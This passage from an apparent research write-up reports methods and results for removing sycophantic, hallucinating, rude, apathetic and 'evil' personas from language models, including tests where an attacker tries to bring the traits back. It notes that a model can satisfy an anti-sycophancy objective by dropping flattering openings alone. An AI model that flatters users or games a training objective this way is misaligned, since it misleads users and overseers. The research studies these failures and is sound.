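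Li and colleagues' method, PACE, compares the model's activation just before it answers under a bad instruction with its activation under a matched good one. Training pushes the first activation's component along the persona vector below that of the second, and aligns the rest of the first activation with the second. For sycophancy in Gemma-4-12B, suppressing the persona direction alone scored 18 out of 100 and aligning the rest alone scored 15, but doing both scored 59. Much of what controls the persona therefore seems to lie outside its vector.

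The table shows how removing each persona changed the average score on four tests of general ability, with the forgetting score in brackets.

| Persona removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | −2.9 (100) | −0.1 (80) | −2.4 (78) |
| Hallucinating | −4.8 (94) | +0.3 (94) | −4.7 (76) |
| Impolite | −4.9 (100) | −1.7 (100) | −5.2 (100) |
| Apathetic | −4.4 (100) | −3.6 (100) | −5.7 (100) |

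Removing sycophancy did less damage to the rest of the model than removing rudeness or apathy in all three models, including Llama, where PACE removed all three traits completely. We would expect the opposite if traits that matter more for safety were more entangled with the rest of the model. Evil, the most dangerous persona, was also harder to bring back in Llama than sycophancy or hallucination. When an attacker made five attempts per question, the forgetting score stayed at 91.5 for evil but fell to 75.5 for sycophancy and 70.5 for hallucination. The comparison is limited, because the models were acting on explicit instructions and none of the personas involved resisting oversight.

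Removing sycophancy may also improve a benign trait. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, trained models against their own flattering answers. They gave little weight to the first 15 tokens, because otherwise a model can satisfy the objective by dropping openings such as "You are absolutely right!" without changing the rest of the answer. In Llama-3-8B, sycophantic answers to philosophy questions, which were not used in training, fell from 94.8% to 43.2%, close to the 36.5% expected from guessing. An automatic judge of creative writing preferred the new model's work to the original's 88% of the time. But scores rose only from 40.2 to 42.0 on a second writing test and from 81.6 to 82.5 on a word-association test, so the judge's preference may reflect a change of style more than greater creativity.
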